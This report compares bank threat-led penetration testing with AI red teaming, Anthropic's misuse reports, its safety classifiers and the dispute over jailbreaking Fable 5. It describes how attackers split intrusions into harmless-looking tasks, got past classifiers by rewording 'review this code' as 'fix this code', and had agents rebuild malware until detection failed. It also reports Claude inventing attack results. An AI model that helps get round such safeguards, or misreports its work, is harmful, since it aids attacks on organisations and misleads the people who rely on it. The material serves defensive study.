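### From intelligence to a live attack

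The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a test with four phases. First, the bank being tested and its regulator agree which services to test, and the bank hires two accredited firms. Second, one firm gathers intelligence on groups that might attack the bank, looks for information those groups could find about it, and writes attack scenarios. Third, the other firm carries out the scenarios against the bank's live systems. Fourth, the bank plans its repairs and the regulator supervises them. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test.

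Suppose the intelligence firm learns that a gang has been phoning helpdesks to ask for password resets. It might write a scenario in which this gang wants to reach the bank's payment system. The testers would look up employees' names online, phone the helpdesk and try to get from one employee's account to the payment system, while the bank's security staff respond to what they believe is a real attack.

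The European Central Bank's version, TIBER-EU, follows much the same steps. Denmark's banks began taking part voluntarily in 2019, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, now requires significant institutions to undergo the tests at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). By June 2026, authorities had notified around 80 banking groups, according to the think tank Eurofi (2026).

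The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A bank must choose at least three scenarios, and one may involve an invented future threat. This partly answers the objection that imitating known attackers prepares a bank only for past attacks. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The bank keeps it secret from most employees, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

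Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the inner defences within the time available. But if they needed a leg-up to get into a bank's network and then reached its payment system, the bank has learned that its inner defences are weak, not whether the imitated gang would have got in.

### What the bank tests find

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests in which testers imitated state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Systems lacked security updates, employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, accounts had more access than they needed, and helpdesks did not properly check who was calling. Monitoring software was often too poorly tuned to detect the early stages of an attack.

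The total of 469 doesn't give a success rate, because the Bank doesn't publish the number of failed attempts. A single intrusion also involves many tactics, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many serious breaches. TIBER tests don't produce a ranking, and Bundesbank's *TIBER Short Read* states that nobody passes or fails.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the findings with real attacks. The criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded IT helpdesks to reset passwords. Volt Typhoon, which has targeted critical infrastructure in the US, relies on valid accounts to stay inside networks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a Windows flaw for which an update already existed. The tests found the kinds of weaknesses that attackers use, but some of this agreement is to be expected, because the intelligence firms base their scenarios on what such groups have done before.

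A better check would compare a bank's test results with how intruders later broke into that bank. The Bank of England's summary contains no such comparison, and outsiders can't make one from it because it names no firms. TIBER participants may share their findings with one another, but anonymously. Repairs made after a test would also complicate the comparison. Regulators are better placed to make it, because they see the test reports and can order a CBEST test after an incident. They could count how many later intruders used a route the testers had found and how many used one they had missed.

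Even a good test shows only how secure a bank was when it was tested. A commentator quoted by Professional Security calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends adding automated checks between them.

### A hundred AI products

Microsoft's AI red team works similarly but less formally. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations since 2021, covering both models and the applications built on them. The team starts with a plausible harm and works backwards to how someone, malicious or not, might cause it. In one operation, testers posed as distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond.

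Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model that accepts images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on an image. In a video-processing application, an attacker could reach internal systems through an outdated piece of ordinary software. Testing the AI model alone would not have revealed this flaw, however strong the attack.

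The claim about simple methods is based on professional experience, since Microsoft published no success rates or side-by-side comparison. The team also recommends trying simple techniques first, so it was bound to find many weaknesses that simple techniques can exploit. Microsoft takes part of its case from the study of phishing pages by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

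Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark can rank many models on the same questions, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. A red team can look for new harms in a particular product. Microsoft's testers, for instance, connected a language model to speech software and built an automated phone scammer. They got the model to comply partly by telling it that no users would be harmed. Once a red team has described such a harm, other people can write a benchmark for it.

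How much red teaming reveals depends on how people do it. Feffer and Sinha (*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024) found that AI developers and regulators had not settled on what the term means, and argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". DORA's rules, by contrast, specify the length of the attack, the number of scenarios and the testers' experience.

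### Testing for cyber misuse in 2026

Cyber misuse is hard to test for because defenders and attackers ask for the same things, such as a program that scans a network for weak points. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI, a company that sells such tests, handles this. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, then score how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. Supplying a working scanner is rated medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request.

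Scale tried 1,849 prompts on six models in September 2026. The worst, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, so they grade whole conversations. But all 1,849 prompts were single messages, so the percentages don't measure resistance to jobs split across several messages. A model in the group below 1% might refuse nearly every openly harmful request and still complete an attack one piece at a time.

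Imitating a long attack also takes time, which testers increasingly lack. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers in July 2026 had only days with a new model, down from weeks. They often shared one connection with a usage cap. One company wanted to build a harder test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. AI companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have a reason not to annoy them. Under these conditions, running a fixed benchmark is much easier than imitating a campaign that lasts weeks.

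### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal organisations' data and extort money by threatening to publish their records. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some of the ransoms reached half a million dollars, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*.

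Anthropic has described Claude's share of this work in two ways. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reports. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both can be true if the criminal directed the work and Claude carried it out, but neither statement quantifies Claude's share, so neither can be compared with test results. The criminal had hit the 17 organisations by the time Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic then built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method, according to Tenable (2025).

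Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the second campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, or 4% of the total time at the upper end of both ranges. Claude's share evidently depends on what one counts, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at its estimate.

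The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. It passed these to separate copies of Claude without revealing the attack's malicious purpose.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. The company spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims. The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported stolen passwords that didn't work. A lenient jailbreak judge would have counted such answers as successes.

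### Requests that look harmless one at a time

HarmBench and JailbreakBench could not reveal this method because their attacks all start from requests a model should refuse. A model that completes a routine security task for an honest tester has done nothing wrong. Rando and colleagues had raised the problem of split-up questions in 2025 but did not measure how well splitting worked.

Microsoft's scenario test came closer. Its testers got a model to comply by giving it a false assurance, months before the spies used a false job description. The testers also chained several steps in an attack on one product. But Bullwinkel and colleagues describe no test in which testers split an entire intrusion into harmless-looking tasks for a model.

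Better filtering of individual requests can't solve the problem if attackers' requests look exactly like those of honest testers. A filter that blocked half of the attackers' requests would also block half of the honest ones. A monitor has to combine evidence from many requests. In a simple model where requests are independent, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker after $n$ requests are

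$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\cdot r^{\,n}$$

where $\text{odds}_0$ are the odds before any requests and $r$ is how many times likelier an attacker is than an honest user to send such a request. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and $r$ is 1.01, so a single request reveals almost nothing. After 1,000 requests, the odds have grown by a factor of about 21,000, and the account is about twice as likely to belong to an attacker as to an honest user. If the attacker spreads the same requests over ten accounts, the odds for each are only about 1 in 3,700.

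Real requests are related to one another, so the evidence would build up more slowly than in the calculation. The calculation still helps explain why a long campaign can be easier to detect than any single step, and why grading one conversation at a time may not be enough. The spies' software kept track of the attack across many sessions, and a grader who read only one session might have seen nothing wrong.

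In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein compared the espionage group with other misusers of Claude. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year and classified each account's attack techniques using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods for breaking into computer systems. The group had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group differed from the others in its use of software that let Claude choose and carry out many steps in sequence, for which ATT&CK has no entry.

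The Bank of England describes its testers' tactics using the same catalogue. A red team could therefore reproduce every technique on the espionage group's list but work much more slowly than the group. The bank being tested would still learn about its weak passwords, but it might overestimate how long its staff would have to respond.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score measures how concerning a case is, and the researchers state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They selected only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to analyse, so the sample has the same bias as other records of detected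 attacks. Better detection may also explain some of the increase.

### Successors in 2026

By the following year, many other attackers had adopted the espionage group's way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

| Operators | Organisations targeted | Reported results |
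|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No total given | Among other thefts, data from about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's live systems |
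| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

Anthropic writes that the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen credentials, outdated devices, exposed services and phishing. The Bank of England's testers had found several of the same weaknesses in British financial firms. This overlap is better evidence than the comparison with older attacks, because these intrusions happened after most or all of the tests. But the victims were different organisations, and these weaknesses are so common that predicting their use takes little foresight.

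Some operators also found new flaws. The French-speaking activist attacked at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock and found several that nobody had reported. A scenario limited to an attacker's known methods would omit these flaws, although it could allow for an attacker having an unpublished one.

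When a security product detected the Russian-speaking group's malware, AI agents automatically altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. A red team that replays the group's old malware doesn't test defences against this adaptation. The DORA rules allow testers to change their plan with approval, but a person rewriting the malware by hand would still be slower than the group.

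Stolen access keys create a different problem for tests that estimate what a jailbreak costs. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys to AI services, so the keys' owners paid for the computation and the activity appeared to come from them. FAR.AI's prices are based on what a tester pays for each attempt, so they would greatly overstate this attacker's expenses. Banning an account also hinders an attacker less if they have another stolen key.

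The attackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber operations on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards, although there was a dispute that summer about jailbreaking Fable 5. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have found the other models good enough, or used the stronger ones without Anthropic detecting it.

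### What outsiders can check

The November 2025 report contained no internet addresses, file signatures or domain names that other companies could look for in their own records. Critics objected that security firms normally publish such details. The National (2026) later quoted a social media user with a similar complaint, that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these cases, since it argues that the abilities attackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defence. But it also published unflattering details about Claude, such as the invented passwords.

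The September 2026 report is easier to check. It names malware and some of the domains the attackers used, and includes lists of their internet addresses. Microsoft had also reported in July on one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. That supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions, but it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to them.

The reports also don't establish how much Claude added to the attackers' capabilities. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, broader and deeper an attack became with AI, but it can't observe what the same people would have done without Claude. They might have used an open-weight model, and Scale's worst performer answered 44% of harmful prompts. A controlled trial could measure the difference by having people of similar skill attack a practice network with Claude, an open-weight model or ordinary tools. An independent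 investigator would need Anthropic's logs to check the estimate of 80% to 90%.

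## Anthropic's classifiers and the Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic guards its most capable models with *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block certain kinds of help. The company designs each one to counter a threat it has described in advance, such as a person trying to make a chemical weapon. It also publishes much of its testing, so outsiders can compare what testers found before a release with what others found afterwards.

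### Ten questions and one method

Anthropic designed the first version of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so one good answer is of little use to an attacker. The easiest way to get all the answers needed is a single method that works on every question, called a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore tested mainly for universal jailbreaks and accepted that a few isolated answers might get through.

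The developers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. They used a language model to turn the list into many example conversations, then trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway.

In a bug bounty, 183 people attacked an early version of the classifiers over about two months for prizes of up to $15,000. To succeed, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. The grading was stricter than in many jailbreak benchmarks. The grader compared each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and checked for technical depth and concrete steps.

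The early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused too many requests and required too much computation for everyday use. Anthropic retrained them, and the new version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over an unprotected model and increased computation by 23.7%.

### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic put a retrained version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants now had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

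The bounty and the public demonstration involved similar amounts of effort, but only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. The difference could be chance, because by the rule FAR.AI used for its lower bound, zero successes in 3,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of one per 1,000 hours, and at that rate 3,700 hours would produce three or four successes. The attackers in the demonstration also had two fewer questions to answer, and the retraining may have helped them, since a classifier that lets through more harmless requests may also let through more disguised harmful ones.

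The bounty's result of no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours was therefore accurate but easy to misread. It didn't mean that the public wouldn't find one soon, and the public did find one within weeks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. The old classifiers checked the question and the answer separately, so an attacker could spread a harmful exchange across the two and make each look harmless. The new *exchange classifier* checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a *probe*, a small calculation on the model's internal signals, screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. The combined system used about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier would need alone, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

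In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked various versions. By the same rule as before, 1,700 hours without a success rules out only success rates above about one per 570 hours. This is weaker evidence than the first bounty gave, so the number of hours doesn't establish that the new classifiers are much harder to break, though they may well be.

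### From effort to risk

Hours of red teaming also don't measure harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model can make a *safety case*, which a British defence standard defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help, or that safeguards keep attackers from getting it.

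*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the argument about safeguards for an imaginary developer. Red-teamers first measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would be put off by that effort, and how much the rest would gain. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{added harm per year}=N\cdot q(c)\cdot(s_1-s_0)\cdot H$$

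Here $N$ is the number of people who would attempt a given attack in a year, $c$ is the effort needed to break the safeguards, and $q(c)$ is the share of them who would make that effort. An attacker succeeds with probability $s_1$ using the unblocked model and $s_0$ using whatever else is available, and each success does harm $H$.

Suppose 200 people a year would attempt an attack that does $10 million of damage if it succeeds, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, the model adds an expected $40 million of harm a year. If safeguards mean that a jailbreak takes a week of skilled work, and only 5% of the attackers would do that work, the added harm falls to $2 million a year.

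That holds only while each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If somebody posts one online, $c$ drops to a few minutes, and harm returns to the equivalent of $40 million a year until the developer fixes the problem. If the fix takes a month, the leak alone causes harm equivalent to about $3.3 million. *An Example Safety Case* uses one month as a placeholder for this reaction time and has the developer keep measuring the risk after release.

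The red team measures only $c$, and the developer has to estimate the other quantities. But the formula separates how hard it is to get past a safeguard from how much an attacker gains by doing so, which people later confused in the argument over Fable 5.

### Fable 5 before its release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers. When these flag a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

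Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that, without the classifiers, the new model wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers use the two-stage design of the 2026 version. When nobody was trying to evade them, they flagged 407 of 410 runs of an exploit-writing benchmark, though only after an average of 27 turns.

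Anthropic's safety case therefore used both kinds of argument. The classifiers were supposed to keep attackers from reaching the new abilities, and the model that answered instead had only abilities that were already available to the public.

To test the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. These are some of the results:

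| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
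| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A Firefox exploit, plus several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) summarises the testing as thousands of hours in total without a universal jailbreak. The summary is accurate, but readers could easily overestimate what it shows. At least 1,000 of those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8, whose probe was necessarily different from Fable 5's because each probe reads the internal signals of one particular model. Bounty participants also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, while a real attacker could do both.

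The claim also depends on the definition of "universal". Anthropic meant a method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, including long ones. FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 the following month, requires only that a method work on 75% of the requests in a domain, most of which take a single message. The UK institute's first jailbreak, which took a few hours, got answers about finding and exploiting software flaws. It might have met FAR.AI's definition, but the institute published no success rate.

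Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts, and it stated at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to detect successful attacks by monitoring, so it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. The public could match the testers' effort very quickly. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour trying to break it, that adds up to 1,000 hours.

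### Three days in June

The first claims of a jailbreak came almost at once. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. It said a real jailbreak must get past the classifiers and give meaningful help towards serious harm.

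Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Before the launch, another outside tester had tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cyber questions, and none had worked. The two results may be compatible, since 0DIN had its own collection and may have used different questions. Both testers found Fable 5 much harder to break than its predecessors.

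Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

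Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

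### "Fix this code"

Amazon has not published its report. The most detailed account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic asked her to review the report before the government acted. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

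Asking a model to fix code is often harmless, but the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. A script that tests a repair usually has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop, so it may also work as an attack on unrepaired copies of the software.

Anthropic's account changed slightly as the company learned more. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few known, minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

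### Why Amazon and the government were worried

Amazon's researchers said their method could get around the safeguards and obtain information that someone could use in a cyberattack. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. In a statement to Axios, it said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks because it is a large cloud provider.

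The letter gave no details, so the government's reasoning has to be pieced together from the accounts of unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fortune (2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the government's worries. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic withdrew the access when the government asked, but officials trusted Anthropic less afterwards.

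Administration officials also thought Anthropic was too relaxed about Amazon's finding. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's first position was that this was "not a real issue". A person close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to deal with the problem. The administration also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility, but it had also told the government about the launch several times, and a person close to the company says officials did not object.

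The strongest part of the government's case holds whether or not Amazon's examples were dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Amazon got past the safeguards by changing a few words. If that works on an easy flaw, it might also work on a difficult one that only Mythos 5 can find, and the government had no quick way to rule this out.

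### What other models could do

Anthropic responded by running Amazon's examples on other models. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In the safety-case formula, $s_1-s_0$ was close to zero for these tasks, so an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass, however easy it was.

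Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that any attempt to block this work would make the model worse for them. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 a day later. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They knew about the report mainly through Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

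Anthropic states that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons with other models in *Redeploying Fable 5* cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The comparisons are convincing for those flaws. They don't show what the method would do with harder ones, because a test on flaws that every model can find can't reveal an advantage for the best model. A better test would ask Fable 5 to fix code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss.

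In its first public response, Anthropic objected that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for it. The release supports Anthropic's complaint that the government had no consistent standard, though it isn't evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

### A margin of harmless requests

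Part of the disagreement came from requests that Anthropic blocks even though it considers them harmless. No classifier can perfectly separate harmful from harmless cyber requests, so Anthropic allows only those that look very clearly safe. It calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a *safety margin*, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary work. Suppose a million requests include 100 from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 95 of these and 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. With a wider one, it might block 99 attacks and 3% of the harmless requests, or about 30,000. That is about 5,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional attack stopped. Blocking a harmless request to Fable 5 is less disruptive than it sounds, because Opus 4.8 usually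 answers instead. Security workers still complained on launch day that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks.

Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block once the model was back. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
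| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from errors |

Amazon's method falls into more than one of these categories. Fixing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that weaker models can also find is low-risk. But writing exploits is high-risk whether or not other models can do it, so by this list the classifiers probably should have blocked the single exploit demonstration.

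Anthropic also distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unblock. A *minor* jailbreak unblocks a request in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but nothing clearly harmful. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, such as exploiting a particular browser flaw. Universal jailbreaks concern Anthropic most. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. That seems generous for a report that included an exploit, though a small model could also write the exploit.

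The safety margin makes minor jailbreaks more common, because blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to get a harmless request past the block. To an outsider, each of these looks like a failure of the safeguards, because the model refuses a request and then complies when it is reworded. Only someone who knows where the developer draws the line between the margin and real danger can tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and Anthropic had not yet published its detailed list when Amazon ran its tests.

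### Any bypass, or a useful one

The government treated the bypass itself as the failure. According to press accounts reported by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. This is close to a general worst-case evaluation, in which one successful attack means the system fails. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the bypass by what an attacker would gain from it, as in a threat-specific evaluation. The two sides could therefore agree on what Fable 5 had done and still reach opposite conclusions from the same few lines of output.

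Before the release, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that opened up the model's cyber abilities in general. That claim covered only what an attacker could gain, and the system card described several people who had got past the classifiers. An official who heard "thousands of hours" and "no universal jailbreak" might still have been surprised when Amazon got past the classifiers within three days.

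The detailed test results predicted Amazon's finding quite well. ALICE, one of the outside testers, couldn't get the model to complete any of the test tasks, but it had reported that the classifiers were inconsistent in blocking borderline requests that could serve either attack or defence. "Review this code" and "fix this code" are a good example of this inconsistency. The UK institute had shown that skilled people could get single answers from the model within hours. Anthropic's short public summary left out both results.

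Anthropic's tests for capability gain used tasks that older models could usually complete, so a success would show that the classifiers had failed, but not that the attacker had gained anything. Its automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks, and Anthropic discounted this partly because some of them were simple and useful to defenders. That may be right, but the company later made the same argument about Amazon's report, and it would have been more persuasive if the tests had also included tasks that only the new model could do.

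There is little evidence from real attackers. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the shutdown, and the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report all used other models.

### The return and its cost

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington, but talks ended on 16 June without an agreement. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

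Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The company reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view matters because the agency is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but Anthropic is the only source for that view.

The 99% figure comes from a static test of the one method that Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. It shows that Anthropic fixed the problem the government had complained about, but it's a poor estimate of how well the classifier will handle a new wording. Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

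Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the method, but she was right that the model would get worse. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. If Amazon's method gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic maintained, then blocking it inconvenienced ordinary programmers without protecting anyone from it. The change is easier to justify if the same wording could also have got the model to do something harder.

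After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries keep working. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, because it is better at cyber tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. It also reports finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

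## Severity scores for software flaws and for jailbreaks

The two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has had a standard severity score for two decades. Researchers can check whether those scores predicted attacks because software security, unlike AI security, also has a large record of which flaws attackers went on to use.

### How bad and how likely

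By June 2026, more than 318,000 publicly known software flaws had identifiers, called CVE numbers. Companies can't fix all their flaws quickly, so they have to decide which to fix first. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that the median company fixes about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

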